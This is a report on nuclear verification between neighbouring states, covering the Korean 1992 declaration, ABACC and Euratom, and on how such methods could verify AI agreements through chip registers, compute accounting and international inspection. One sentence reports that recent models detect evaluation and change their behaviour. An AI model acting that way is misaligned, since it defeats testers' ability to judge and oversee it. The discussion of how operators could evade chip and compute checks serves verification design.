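The United States had long kept nuclear weapons in South Korea, and North Korea had campaigned against them since the 1950s. North Korea wanted a nuclear-free zone that would also have barred visits by American ships and aircraft able to carry such weapons. South Korea relied on American nuclear protection and would not agree.

Cheon (1994), in *Regional Non-Nuclear Options from South Korea's Perspective*, describes how quickly the two Koreas' positions changed in late 1991. In September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate tactical nuclear weapons. In November, the South Korean president, Roh Tae-woo, renounced nuclear weapons and the reprocessing and enrichment plants that could supply material for them. In December, he declared that there were no nuclear weapons in South Korea. Eight days later, the North dropped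 its proposal for a zone and presented a draft that largely copied the South's. Cheon suggests that the North needed better relations with the United States and Japan, which wanted the nuclear problem settled first.

The Joint Declaration, which took effect on 19 February 1992, banned nuclear weapons, reprocessing and enrichment in both countries. For verification, the text published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs provides for inspections of subjects "chosen by the other side and agreed upon between the two sides". A Joint Nuclear Control Commission, which first met on 19 March, was to work out the procedures.

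Each government could therefore refuse any site, or hold up all inspections by not agreeing on the procedures. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has much less freedom, because it accepts inspection of all its declared material when it signs. The North had a particular reason to want a veto. It was finishing a reprocessing plant, which it called a "radiochemical laboratory", at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre.

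### What each side wanted to inspect

| | South Korea's proposal | North Korea's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Equal numbers, and the same kinds of site on each side | Both sides remove the other's suspicions at the same time |
| Sites in the North | Nuclear sites and military bases | Yongbyon only |
| Sites in the South | Nuclear sites and military bases, including American ones | All American bases at once |
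| Amount of inspection | 56 places a year on each side | One nuclear complex in exchange for all the bases |
| Short-notice inspections | Up to 12 times a year, with 24 hours' notice and no right of refusal | None |

Accounts differ on how many of the 56 places would have been military. Cheon counts 20 bases. NTI's *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea on the Denuclearization* reports a proposal for at least 16 inspections a year of nuclear sites and 40 of military bases, also a total of 56.

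South Korea called its short-notice visits "inspections with no sanctuaries". The North objected that they broke the declaration, and it was right about the text, which required both sides to agree to inspections, because the host could not refuse these visits. But they were the part of the plan most likely to uncover hidden activity. Suppose the North had hidden a workshop in one of 100 possible places. If the South chose 12 different places at random each year, it would have a 12% chance of visiting the workshop in the first year, or more if intelligence had narrowed the list. If the North could veto sites, it would refuse a visit to the workshop. The refusal might look suspicious, but the North could disguise it by refusing harmless sites as well.

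The North's demand to see every American base at once also had some technical logic. Bombs, unlike Yongbyon's reactor, can be moved overnight, so inspectors who visit bases one by one cannot show that none has any bombs. But the North was asking for extraordinary military access in exchange for one complex, which the IAEA was about to inspect anyway under the comprehensive safeguards agreement the North had signed in January 1992. South Korea argued that a site already open to the IAEA was not a fair exchange for bases that no outsider had seen.

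In December 1991 the South had proposed a much smaller start. It offered to let the North inspect Kunsan airbase and one civilian nuclear facility in return for inspections of Sunchon airbase and Yongbyon, all by the end of January 1992. The trial inspections depended on both sides first agreeing to give up reprocessing facilities, and the North put off the discussion.

### The talks collapse

In March 1992 the two governments aimed to write the inspection rules within about two months and start inspections within 20 days after that. But at the commission's first meeting, the North said its agreements with the South were only statements of intent. By the end of May the commission had met five times without producing any rules. In June the South offered to let the North inspect American bases if the North opened its own bases in return. The North did not accept, and in July it rejected inspections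 at 24 hours' notice.

According to the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Looming North Korean Nuclear Threat*, the dispute shifted in the autumn to Team Spirit, a large exercise that American and South Korean forces had held since 1976. The allies had cancelled the 1992 exercise as a concession but planned to hold one in 1993 because the inspection talks had made no progress. South Korea offered to cancel the 1993 exercise if the two sides agreed on rules by the end of November and began inspections by 20 December, but the North wanted the cancellation first.

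Cancelling an exercise was easier to reverse than admitting inspectors. The allies could cancel an exercise one year and hold it the next, as they had just shown, but the North could not take back what inspectors had learned. This gave the North a reason to insist that the allies make their concession first. The South also had a reason not to give way, because it had already cancelled one exercise and received no inspections in return.

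At the commission's 13th and last meeting, on 25 January 1993, the North refused to negotiate until the allies called off the Team Spirit exercise, according to NTI. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. Asia Business Daily attributes the decision to Team Spirit and to IAEA pressure for special inspections of two facilities at Yongbyon. Because the North was resisting inspections by an international body as well as by its rival, a more neutral inspectorate would probably not have solved the problem.

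### Two accounts of the failure

In June 2026 South Korea's unification ministry released 3,836 pages of records of the negotiations. Herald Economy's *사반세기 전 ‘비핵화 공동선언’ 막전막후…남북 32차례 치열한 협상* (2026) reports that the two sides met 32 times. The North's delegates called Team Spirit a rehearsal for nuclear war and compared its planners to robbers. They said that they faced an American nuclear threat and that the South would not let them confirm that the American nuclear weapons were gone.

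An official at the ministry blamed the North's uncompromising attitude and delaying tactics, but also the South's lack of negotiating skill. The records lend some support to the second criticism. At the 13th meeting, which Herald Economy places in December 1992 rather than January, the South's chairman handed his counterpart a newspaper with a photograph of Kim Il-sung and Stalin. The North's chairman tore it up. The South's chairman asked why he was tearing a picture of the Great Leader, and the horrified northern delegation accused him of provocation.

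Cheon, who worked at a government research institute in Seoul, gave three reasons for the failure in 1994. The two Koreas hardly trusted each other. The North resisted all openness, and had even refused to let observers attend military exercises. Neither country could monitor much of the other from a distance, so verification depended entirely on visits, the most intrusive method. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted such visits only after years of hotlines, notifications and exchanges of data.

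Cheon also criticised both governments for making proposals the other could never accept. He wanted the South to drop its proposal for inspections that could not be refused, and the North to drop its demands to inspect all American bases at once and to learn the history of American weapons in the South. Inspectors would then concentrate on nuclear material and facilities and visit military bases only in exceptional cases. This would have been easier to negotiate, but it would have given the South little chance of finding hidden sites, which were a large part of what it feared.

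The declaration did not stop the North from reprocessing plutonium, enriching uranium or building nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the South Korean government stopped making denuclearisation its first demand. It kept this as a long-term goal but would concentrate on preventing new developments, according to the South China Morning Post's *Seoul drops ‘denuclearisation-first’ stance on Pyongyang* (2026).

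### Why Brazil and Argentina succeeded

Before they created ABACC, Brazil and Argentina had worked together for eleven years, and their technical experts had visited each other's enrichment plants. The two Koreas, by contrast, signed their first general agreement on reconciliation in December 1991 and planned to begin nuclear inspections the following June.

Trust can't be the whole explanation, because countries that trusted each other completely would not need inspections. The American and Soviet governments did not trust each other, but they had satellites, so each could check some of what the other's inspectors and officials told it. Cheon therefore suggested that the Koreas try observation flights, perhaps by joining the Open Skies Treaty, which 27 countries had signed in March 1992. Flights reveal less than site visits and disturb nobody on the ground, so a secretive government might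 accept them sooner.

The South American programmes were also more alike. Both countries had enrichment plants that worried the other, so inspections could address similar concerns on each side. In Korea, the North would have learned little from inspecting the South's nuclear facilities, which had been under IAEA safeguards since 1975. It wanted to see military bases instead, while the South was mainly worried about a plutonium plant in the North. Giving each side the same number of inspections could not resolve this difference.

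Some of the most important sites in Korea were American bases, and the United States had not signed the declaration. When Roh announced that the South was free of nuclear weapons, the North replied that Seoul had no authority over American weapons and so could not vouch for their removal. No foreign power had nuclear forces in Brazil or Argentina, so access to foreign bases could not become an issue in their negotiations. If one side fears the forces of the other side's ally, that ally probably has to join the agreement, or at least promise access to its bases before the others sign.

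Brazil and Argentina had also agreed on what to inspect before they set up an inspectorate, because their common accounting system came first. The two Koreas signed their agreement first and left the scope of inspections to a commission in which either side could block a decision. Of the four differences, this was the easiest for negotiators to avoid. They might still have failed to agree on the scope in 1991, but South Korea would then have known, before it cancelled a military exercise, that it had no verification agreement.

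Korean specialists later looked at ABACC. *Bilateral Nuclear Inspections for the Korean Peninsula* cites a paper that Cheon prepared for a February 1995 workshop on the subject.

### What neighbours could add to the IAEA

Inter-Korean inspections would have overlapped with the IAEA's, but Cheon argued that both were worthwhile. He thought inspectors who shared the hosts' language and culture would notice things that foreigners missed. They could also visit uranium mines, refineries, control rooms and annexes, which IAEA inspectors could not normally enter at the time. He also thought that solving the problem without foreigners would be good for Korean sovereignty.

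The point about language is still good, and resembles the claim that ABACC's engineers understand a plant better than the IAEA's inspectors do. But the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted in 1997, has weakened the argument about access, since it covers mines and the other buildings on nuclear sites. Access to places that the IAEA cannot reach is now a reason to create a regional inspectorate only if its members refuse the Protocol, as Brazil does.

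### Inspectorates that existed mostly on paper

European governments had a similar problem with scope and equality in the 1950s. Ozga describes a plan for a European Defence Community in which each member would have needed permission to produce more than 500 grams of fissionable material a year. The plan failed in 1954, partly because France wanted to restrict West Germany without accepting the same limits.

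The Western European Union, a defence alliance of seven countries, then set up an Armaments Control Agency. In principle, its multinational teams could visit production sites and stores and see any record. But governments never ratified the legal instruments that would have let inspectors enter without prior consent, and did not provide money to recruit nuclear experts. The agency therefore had to accept the governments' own inventories as accurate. France considered the nuclear rules discriminatory because they exempted Britain. It refused inspections of its nuclear programme and did not report when it began making weapons.

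Euratom was negotiated at about the same time, and six of those seven countries joined it. It did better mainly because it exempted military material and because a credible inspectorate helped its members obtain the American reactors and enriched fuel they wanted. Britain stayed out at first, partly because it did not want to share nuclear secrets. Governments seem to accept a shared inspectorate more readily if the same rules apply to all of them and refusing would mean losing trade.

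### Proposals for Asia and the Middle East

In the 1990s several analysts proposed an Asian or Pacific counterpart to Euratom, under names such as Asiatom and Pacatom. The American analyst Robert Manning was among those who promoted Pacatom. The proposals generally combined cooperation on reactor safety and spent fuel with some regional checking of nuclear material, which might reassure Japan's neighbours about its plutonium.

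Cheon's description of north-east Asia in 1994 helps explain why no inspectorate followed. The region had territorial disputes, very different political systems, almost no security cooperation and no permanent forum for discussing it. China was a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so equal treatment would have been difficult. Japan had little to gain, because it had already obtained terms as favourable as Euratom's by building a national inspectorate.

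*Analyzing ABACC as a System* (Wright, 2020) outlines a Middle Eastern agency for Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Wright prepared the proposal in a mentorship programme at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The three countries would first agree to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. They would then set up a common accounting system and a joint agency to run it, and sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Wright bases the proposal on similarities with Brazil and Argentina, such as a desire for technological independence and a history of both tension and cooperation.

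The differences are more important. Of the three, only Iran has built enrichment plants, and the Emirates have promised the United States not to enrich or reprocess. Emirati inspectors would inspect centrifuges in Iran, while Iranian inspectors would mostly inspect ordinary power reactors. The United States has forces in the Gulf, and Iran could ask for access to their bases, as North Korea did with US bases in South Korea. With three members, two could also side against the third. ABACC does not have this problem because it has only two members, which divide its posts equally. Wright recognises that the region needs more ways to build trust, but does not explain in the slides how it would get them.

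A shared enrichment plant would give neighbours a different way to watch Iran. During talks in spring 2025, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for power reactors. In the versions the press described, several countries would take part and the IAEA would monitor the work. The negotiators disagreed about where the plant should be. Iran would consider a consortium only if enrichment continued on its own territory, but the United States wanted enrichment there to end. They had not settled the matter when Israel attacked Iran in June.

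Joint ownership would help verification because managers from several countries would find it harder to conspire in a diversion. Ozga quotes European analysts who warned in the 1950s that if a plant's management might help with a diversion, detection became "extremely doubtful" unless inspectors had a large say in running the plant. The partners' engineers could serve as inspectors only if the agreement gave them access to the accounts, the right to take samples and someone to report to. The agreement would also have to deal with what they learned about centrifuges. Even a well-run joint plant would not help inspectors find a secret one elsewhere in Iran.

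### India and Pakistan

Pakistan proposed in 1979 that it and India inspect each other's nuclear facilities. India declined because it regarded nuclear weapons as a global problem and also had to consider China, which a bilateral arrangement would not have covered. Both countries have since tested nuclear weapons, and neither has joined the NPT.

Under an agreement signed in 1988, India and Pakistan each promise not to attack the other's nuclear installations, and every January they exchange lists of the sites covered. They have continued to do so through serious crises, perhaps because the exchange requires so little of them. It may reduce the risk of an attack, but it does not provide safeguards, because neither country's inspectors visit the other's sites to check that the list is complete, and the lists do not include how much material each site holds.

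### Networks and treaty bodies

Several other regional organisations work on safeguards but do not conduct inspections. Unlike them, an inspectorate such as Euratom or ABACC has a right of access to facilities, collects evidence there, and draws its own conclusions about the material.

| Body | Main work related to safeguards | Own routine inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific Safeguards Network | Brings national authorities together to share experience and training | No |
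| ASEANTOM, the network of South-East Asian nuclear regulators | Cooperation and training, alongside work on safety, security and emergencies | No |
| AFCONE, the African Commission on Nuclear Energy | Receives members' reports and handles complaints under Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty | No, the IAEA verifies |

The Asia-Pacific Safeguards Network can help a new authority learn to write accurate reports. It is much easier to set up than an Asian Euratom because governments do not have to give up any control. However, the IAEA can reduce its inspections in a country only if this training improves the country's state system.

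AFCONE has more authority because the Treaty of Pelindaba, which created the African zone, gives it a role in enforcement. If one member accuses another of a breach and the explanation is unsatisfactory, the commission can ask the IAEA to inspect and can send representatives with the inspectors. This division of work makes sense for a continent where few countries have large nuclear facilities. The commission can put regional pressure on a government and leave the measurements to the IAEA, while a permanent African inspectorate would be expensive and have little to inspect.

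## What a national accounting system for AI could count

Every case so far, from the plant at Apollo to ABACC's inspections, involved material that someone could in principle weigh or count. Several researchers have proposed using methods from nuclear safeguards to verify agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), such as a promise not to train models above a certain size. These proposals depend on finding something in AI that can be accounted for as well as uranium can.

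### Four candidates

Accounting requires a quantity that does not increase unnoticed, a way to measure it, defined areas where staff can count it, and someone responsible for keeping the records. For AI, governments could try to count advanced chips, the computing time they supply, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves), or the models' capabilities.

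| | Can it multiply unnoticed? | Can staff measure it? | Where could they count it? | Who could keep the books? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Only through secret manufacture or smuggling | Yes, one by one | Factories, warehouses, data centres | Owners and data centre operators |
| Computing time | No, the number of chips limits it | Partly | Data centres | Operators and cloud companies |
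| Model weights | Yes, by copying | Yes, for known copies | Any large enough storage device | Developers, for known copies |
| Capabilities | Yes, through further training or better use | Not reliably | Wherever someone tests the model | Developers and outside testers |

Counting model weights would not detect theft, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The developer would have one file at the start of the year and one at the end, so the balance would close even if a second copy were running abroad. A digital fingerprint can confirm that a file is the declared one, but not that it is the only copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest keeping the weights in a few very secure, closely monitored data centres. In nuclear terms, this is control rather than accounting, and they warn that protection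 against the most capable governments could take many years to develop.

Capabilities have no dependable unit. A kilogram of uranium is the same at every plant, but a model's score depends on the test and on how the tester prompts the model. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), recent models also detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Nor can the scores of separate models be added to give a total capability. Governments can still test models and make rules based on the results, but they cannot use the scores to draw up a balance as they do for nuclear material.

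Chips are the best candidate for counting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that they are both relatively specialised and relatively bulky compared with AI's other inputs. Datasets and algorithms take up little space, while electricity and water have too many other uses.

A chip register would need a definition of an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart use the criteria in American export controls, which the US government had to revise. The register would also need to weight different chip models, as effective kilograms do for nuclear material. Otherwise an operator could replace 1,000 new chips with 1,000 old ones without changing the total.

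### A balance of chips

Suppose a country starts the year with 100,000 advanced chips of one type. Its data centres receive 20,000, scrap 1,500 and ship 3,000 abroad, and at the end of the year they count 115,100. In the form of the nuclear equation:

100,000 + 20,000 − 1,500 − 3,000 − 115,100 = 400 chips unaccounted for

The count is 400 chips short of the 115,500 in the records. Staff can count chips exactly, as they can sealed fuel assemblies, so the shortage must come from a mistake in the records, a mistake in the count or a real loss. At a uranium plant, a shortage of the same proportion, 0.35%, could easily be measurement error.

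If every chip has its own serial number, the inspector can also find out which 400 are missing and where they were last recorded. This is an advantage over NUMEC's accounts, which could not show when the uranium had disappeared. If the 400 chips are missing from 60 different data centres, they might be failed parts that technicians threw away without filling in a form. If they all came from one delivery, the inspector should check whether that delivery arrived.

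The shortage would not show who had the chips or how they were being used. A perfect balance would not prove that nothing was missing, either. An operator could list 400 working chips as scrapped and sell them, much as a thief at Apollo could have overstated the uranium in scrap. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips all the way from manufacture to destruction, which would make such false reporting harder.

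An operator could also leave dummy chips in the racks. Inspectors using the sampling method they apply to drums would have to test about 660 of the 115,500 listed chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one of 400 dummies. If 5,000 were dummies, about 52 tests would be enough. Large thefts from a declared stock therefore take fairly few tests to detect, provided that the inspectors choose which chips to test and can recognise a fake.

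### How much 400 chips matter

Nobody has set a significant quantity for chips. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. A job that takes 4,000 chips three months would take 400 chips two and a half years, even if the work divided perfectly. A shortage of 400 chips is therefore weak evidence of a secret attempt to train a leading model. But 400 chips could run copies of an existing model, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this might be dangerous even on a small scale.

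Small losses can also add up. If 13 operators were each missing 400 chips, the total would be 5,200, enough for a data centre with 5,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to be able to train a model across many distant sites, for example 20 data centres of that size. They think a government determined to cheat would pay for this even if it cost 30% more than using one site.

The number of chips that should worry an inspector also falls over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. At that rate, 400 chips could do what would have taken 3,600 of the same chips two years earlier. A limit on missing chips would therefore need frequent revision, unlike the 8 kg threshold for plutonium, because the same number of chips could do more each year.

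The chips would be hard to find after they disappeared. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a site with 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate that some 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts, so a 6-megawatt site would not stand out. They therefore prefer to track chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants made the most advanced ones when they wrote.

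The 115,100 chips that are present may matter more than the 400 that are missing, because chips can be used to train a forbidden model without leaving their racks or changing the year-end stock. To make a bomb from declared uranium, by contrast, a government generally has to remove the uranium or process it in a way that changes the accounts.

### Accounting for computing time

Compute accounting is meant to detect this kind of misuse. Baker and colleagues use the term to mean comparing the computing a data centre's chips supplied with the amount its declared jobs needed. The usual unit is the chip-hour, one chip in use for one hour, which the industry also uses to bill customers.

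For example, a data centre that runs 10,000 chips for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours. Suppose each chip can theoretically perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the operator declares jobs that needed 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in total. The inspector can then calculate how many chip-hours the jobs explain:

**Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (theoretical operations per chip-hour × utilisation)**

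Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful work. The answer depends heavily on it.

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained | Equivalent in chips running for all 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.0 million | 1.6 million | 740 |
| 55% | 18.2 million | 3.4 million | 1,580 |
| 60% | 16.7 million | 4.9 million | 2,280 |

Raising the assumed utilisation from 50% to 60% triples the unexplained computing. An operator who achieves 60% when the inspector assumes 50% can hide the work of more than 1,500 chips, but assuming 60% will make an honest operator with slower software appear to be cheating. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high but achievable figure and suggest giving honest operators technical help to reach it. They report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and equipment,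 so an inspector could not use one standard figure everywhere.

They also describe two methods based on sensors. An inspector could measure the chips' power draw and estimate how many operations it would support. This is difficult because efficiency varies with temperature, clock speed and the type of calculation. Chips also often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they may perform more operations than the job needs. Alternatively, the inspector could check whether the pattern of power use and data traffic matches the declared job, but an operator might be able to finish the job in fewer hours while imitating the expected pattern.

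These methods work only if the declared jobs really took place. Baker and colleagues propose re-running random parts of the jobs on computers that both sides trust and checking that the results match. This is like opening a few drums to test a whole declaration, except that an inspector can reweigh a drum later but cannot go back and observe past computing. The operator therefore has to save enough data to repeat the work, and the sensors have to run all the time.

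Compute accounting is one part of a larger framework that Baker and colleagues developed from a literature review and 18 expert interviews. They started from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. Under the framework, inspectors would check that declared work happened as described and obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no hidden data centres existed.

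One paper outlines six largely independent ways to make these checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Ideally, each method would cover all the checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once.

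The technical methods are weaker for now. Baker and colleagues expect that determined governments could get around them until researchers make substantial progress, and precise measurement might require millions of sensors. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but a government might evade them by using only a small group of loyal staff. The framework also does not specify which organisations should do the checking.

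Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that avoids much of the measurement problem. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to anything outside it. They could still use the chips to answer users' questions in text, but could not efficiently train a large model across many groups. Inspectors would check cables and network equipment instead of reconstructing chip-hours, and would not need to see any code. The restriction would also hamper legitimate work with images and video, and new training methods might defeat it.

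### Whether anyone could order a count

Researchers disagree about how soon governments could start counting chips. Scher and Thiergart think a register of chip owners and locations is highly feasible within a year, as are physical counts in data centres. They think tracking chips through the whole supply chain would take one to three years, and making chips report their own location two to four.

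In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) is less optimistic about compulsory counts. The paper matches 24 IAEA tools with possible equivalents for AI, and considers how technically difficult each would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing to use it and how long it would take.

Of the three tools that Krawec discusses in detail, a public database of news, research papers and company announcements about AI rated high, because independent researchers could build it without permission. Voluntary reporting by developers rated medium. Compulsory hardware inventories, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that plants submit, rated low for now, because no central body has the power to demand them.

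These ratings differ mainly because of their assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will similar to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Krawec asks what is possible under present institutions. Neither suggests that counting chips is technically hard.

Krawec's low rating is reasonable for an international inventory but too pessimistic for a national one. A government could require data centres to keep accounts, as nuclear operators must, without waiting for a treaty. The accounts could also cover less than Krawec's inventory, which would include processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems. A list of advanced chips would be enough to draw up a balance.

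### What governments could count in late 2026

Governments already have access to some of the necessary records, but most of these exist for trade, billing or regulation rather than accounting.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences and exporters' reports | Approved or reported transfers | Later resale, and chips that stay in the country |
| Cloud companies' billing data | Type of chip and chip-hours rented | Companies that use their own chips |
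| Electricity meters | Heavy use of power | Whether the work is AI |
| Developers' own reports | Computing used for declared training | Training that nobody declares |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates billing data as usable immediately. Meters built into the chips would be more complete, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner.

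The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Ansari, regulators rely on the developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. A nuclear regulator would be in the same position if it received an operator's material balance report but had no inspector who could open the drums.

American export controls create records of chips that leave the country or move between other countries. On 19 November 2026, a new rule extended these controls by adding licence requirements for advanced computing equipment going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Shipments to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must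 report them.

An export licence permits a seller to ship chips but doesn't prove that they arrived or stayed with the buyer. Ansari points out that the controls themselves include no means of checking how chips are used after sale or detecting diversion through other countries. If Malaysian buyers had to register each chip on arrival, officials could match the serial numbers with the exporter's records, as the IAEA does with reports of nuclear shipments. A missing shipment would show up as a discrepancy, but a buyer who registered the chips and later smuggled them out would go unnoticed until the next physical count.

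The November rule also covers computing time. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule aims to stop customers from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions (BIS (2026)). A chip register could not detect this, because if a Chinese company rented every chip in a Malaysian data centre, all of them would still be in their racks and the balance would be zero.

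To enforce this part of the rule, officials need to know who is using the chips and for how many hours. Cloud companies' billing records contain much of that information, but a customer can split its work among several companies or rent through an intermediary. Each company's records could then be accurate without any of them showing a "significant" amount of computing for that customer. Someone would have to combine the records and find out who ultimately controlled each customer.

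The opening stock would be the hardest figure to obtain. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where existing chips were. A government could require every large data centre on its territory to list its chips on a given date, much as a state sends the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material. But chips that their owners left off this list would never show up as unaccounted for. To find them, officials would have to compare the list with manufacturers' sales records and trace every resale.

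## How far an international AI verifier could rely on national ones

A government may struggle to convince anyone abroad that its register of AI chips is honest, even when it is. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which another state or an international body examines the activity itself, from indirect verification, in which it relies on a domestic regulator. They expect the verifying country to prefer direct verification because it gives more reliable information. The country under inspection will probably prefer a domestic regulator that can protect its secrets. The negotiators of INFCIRC/153 disagreed over much the same question.

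Four designs for AI divide the work differently:

| Design | Who examines the companies | Nuclear precedent | Main premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | National regulators | IAEA assessments of state systems | Governments want their own companies to obey the rules |
| Shared inspection | National and international inspectors together | The IAEA with Euratom and ABACC | The international body can authenticate national results |
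| Mutual inspection | Inspectors from a rival state | ABACC, US–Soviet missile inspections | Each side has something comparable to open |
| Direct inspection | International inspectors | IAEA inspections in states with no regional inspectorate | The leading AI states will admit them |

### Certifying national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would judge whether a country had put agreed safety rules into law and could enforce them. Each country's regulator would license AI companies, large data centres and the training of any model above a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations. Certified countries would ban imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries. Certification could require a country to write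 these trade rules into law, so it would have to change the law to let a violator off.

The proposal borrows from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each government oversees its airlines, and other governments can ban the airlines of a country that does badly. But the US aviation regulator also assesses foreign governments itself, so even in aviation, not every government relies on the international audit alone.

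Nuclear safeguards offer less support for certification. The IAEA assesses state systems, but it still takes its own measurements even where the national regulator is good. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, who compared IAEA inspections with those of a lift company. If a sign named the owner of the house as the lift's inspector, he said, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility".

As Blix's remark suggests, the main weakness of certification is that the regulator answers to the government whose claims are in doubt. A government that sees its leading AI company as a national asset could pass strict laws, get certified and then enforce them leniently.

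Trager and colleagues chose the design partly because they think international inspectors with enough access to judge the most advanced systems would probably spread the techniques behind them. Domestic agencies would serve as a "firewall" against this. The proposal covers only civilian AI, where governments usually have their own reasons to stop reckless companies. Certification makes sense there, just as the American rules after NUMEC made sense as protection against theft, but it would do little if the government itself decided to break an agreement.

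### Sharing inspections

An international body could instead send its inspectors in with the national ones, as the IAEA has done with Euratom since their 1992 partnership. In the earlier example of a chip register, inspectors needed about 52 tests for a 90% chance of finding at least one of 5,000 dummies among 115,500 listed chips. Suppose the national and international teams test 26 each. If there is a 10% chance that the national team conceals whatever it finds, the chance of detection falls only to 88%. If the national team is certain to conceal it, the international team's own 26 tests give a 68% chance. The international team could restore the 90% chance by doing all 52 tests itself, but then the partnership would save it no work.

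Sharing therefore works best with a partner that no single government controls. Europe already had such a partner, Euratom, when the IAEA arrived. AI has no real equivalent. The EU's AI Office serves several countries, but most leading developers are American or Chinese.

Some national bodies have begun to work together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an agreement under which the British and American testing institutes planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. This could help them develop common methods, but the two countries are allies, and neither institute was inspecting the other.

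### Inspection by rivals

The United States and China could also inspect each other. Besides ABACC, the best precedent is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

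Rivals have a good reason to inspect each other carefully, and China and the United States are better matched than the two Koreas were. Both have leading AI companies and large data centres, so each could open the same kind of site that it wanted to inspect. Neither would have to trust an international organisation that the other might influence.

International inspectors could learn an AI company's trade secrets. At the Votkinsk missile factory, inspectors could check for banned missiles at the gate without studying how the factory made them. Watching the gate would reveal little about a banned AI model, because a company could send it out over a network or run it on site. To judge the model, inspectors might have to examine it or how the company trained it, and that information would be valuable to companies in their own country.

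Harack and colleagues suggest a data centre in a neutral country, with hardware and staff that both sides would check. The two sides would agree on the test software, and the machines would run it on a model without showing the model to the inspectors or the test questions to the developer. The data centre would release only a verdict on compliance. If the automatic tests did not settle a dispute, human assessors could look at selected data and answer yes or no. The assessors might then be banned for some years from working for any state or major AI company. In the most sensitive cases they might have to live at an isolated site, though Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most circumstances.

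Parts of this exist, since recent AI chips already support a form of confidential computing. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that this protection is unlikely to withstand attacks from every government. The board found that expert estimates for building stronger protection into the hardware ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Until somebody builds and tests such a system, mutual inspection could cover chips and data centres but probably not the models.

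### Direct international inspection

Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would monitor companies and data centres itself. It would first compare companies' published promises with their behaviour, then try out remote monitoring, and later audit data centres on site. Like the IAEA, it would also help countries benefit from the technology. A separate agreement would deny the most advanced chips to any state without a certified regulatory system.

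Belfield argues that AI training gives inspectors something to inspect because it is a physical process and increasingly conspicuous, in reply to critics who object that AI is only software. If trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of electricity. Many steps in the supply chain also depend on one to three companies, whereas the nuclear goods that suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. This is a good argument for the largest training runs, though Belfield admits that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it.

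State power is a bigger obstacle to international verification than software is. Trager and colleagues point out that the IAEA's compulsory inspections under the NPT apply only to states without nuclear weapons, and that the nuclear powers shared an interest in keeping those weapons from others. The states with the most AI to inspect are also the best able to refuse inspection. Withholding chips would put pressure on countries that import them, but little on the United States, where Nvidia is based.

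Belfield describes the difference between this agency and the certification body as a spectrum, and Trager and colleagues don't separate the two sharply either. The organisation they propose could monitor companies directly for any small state that asked, saving it the cost of building a regulator, though the states that most need monitoring would be the least likely to ask.

### The Uppsala data

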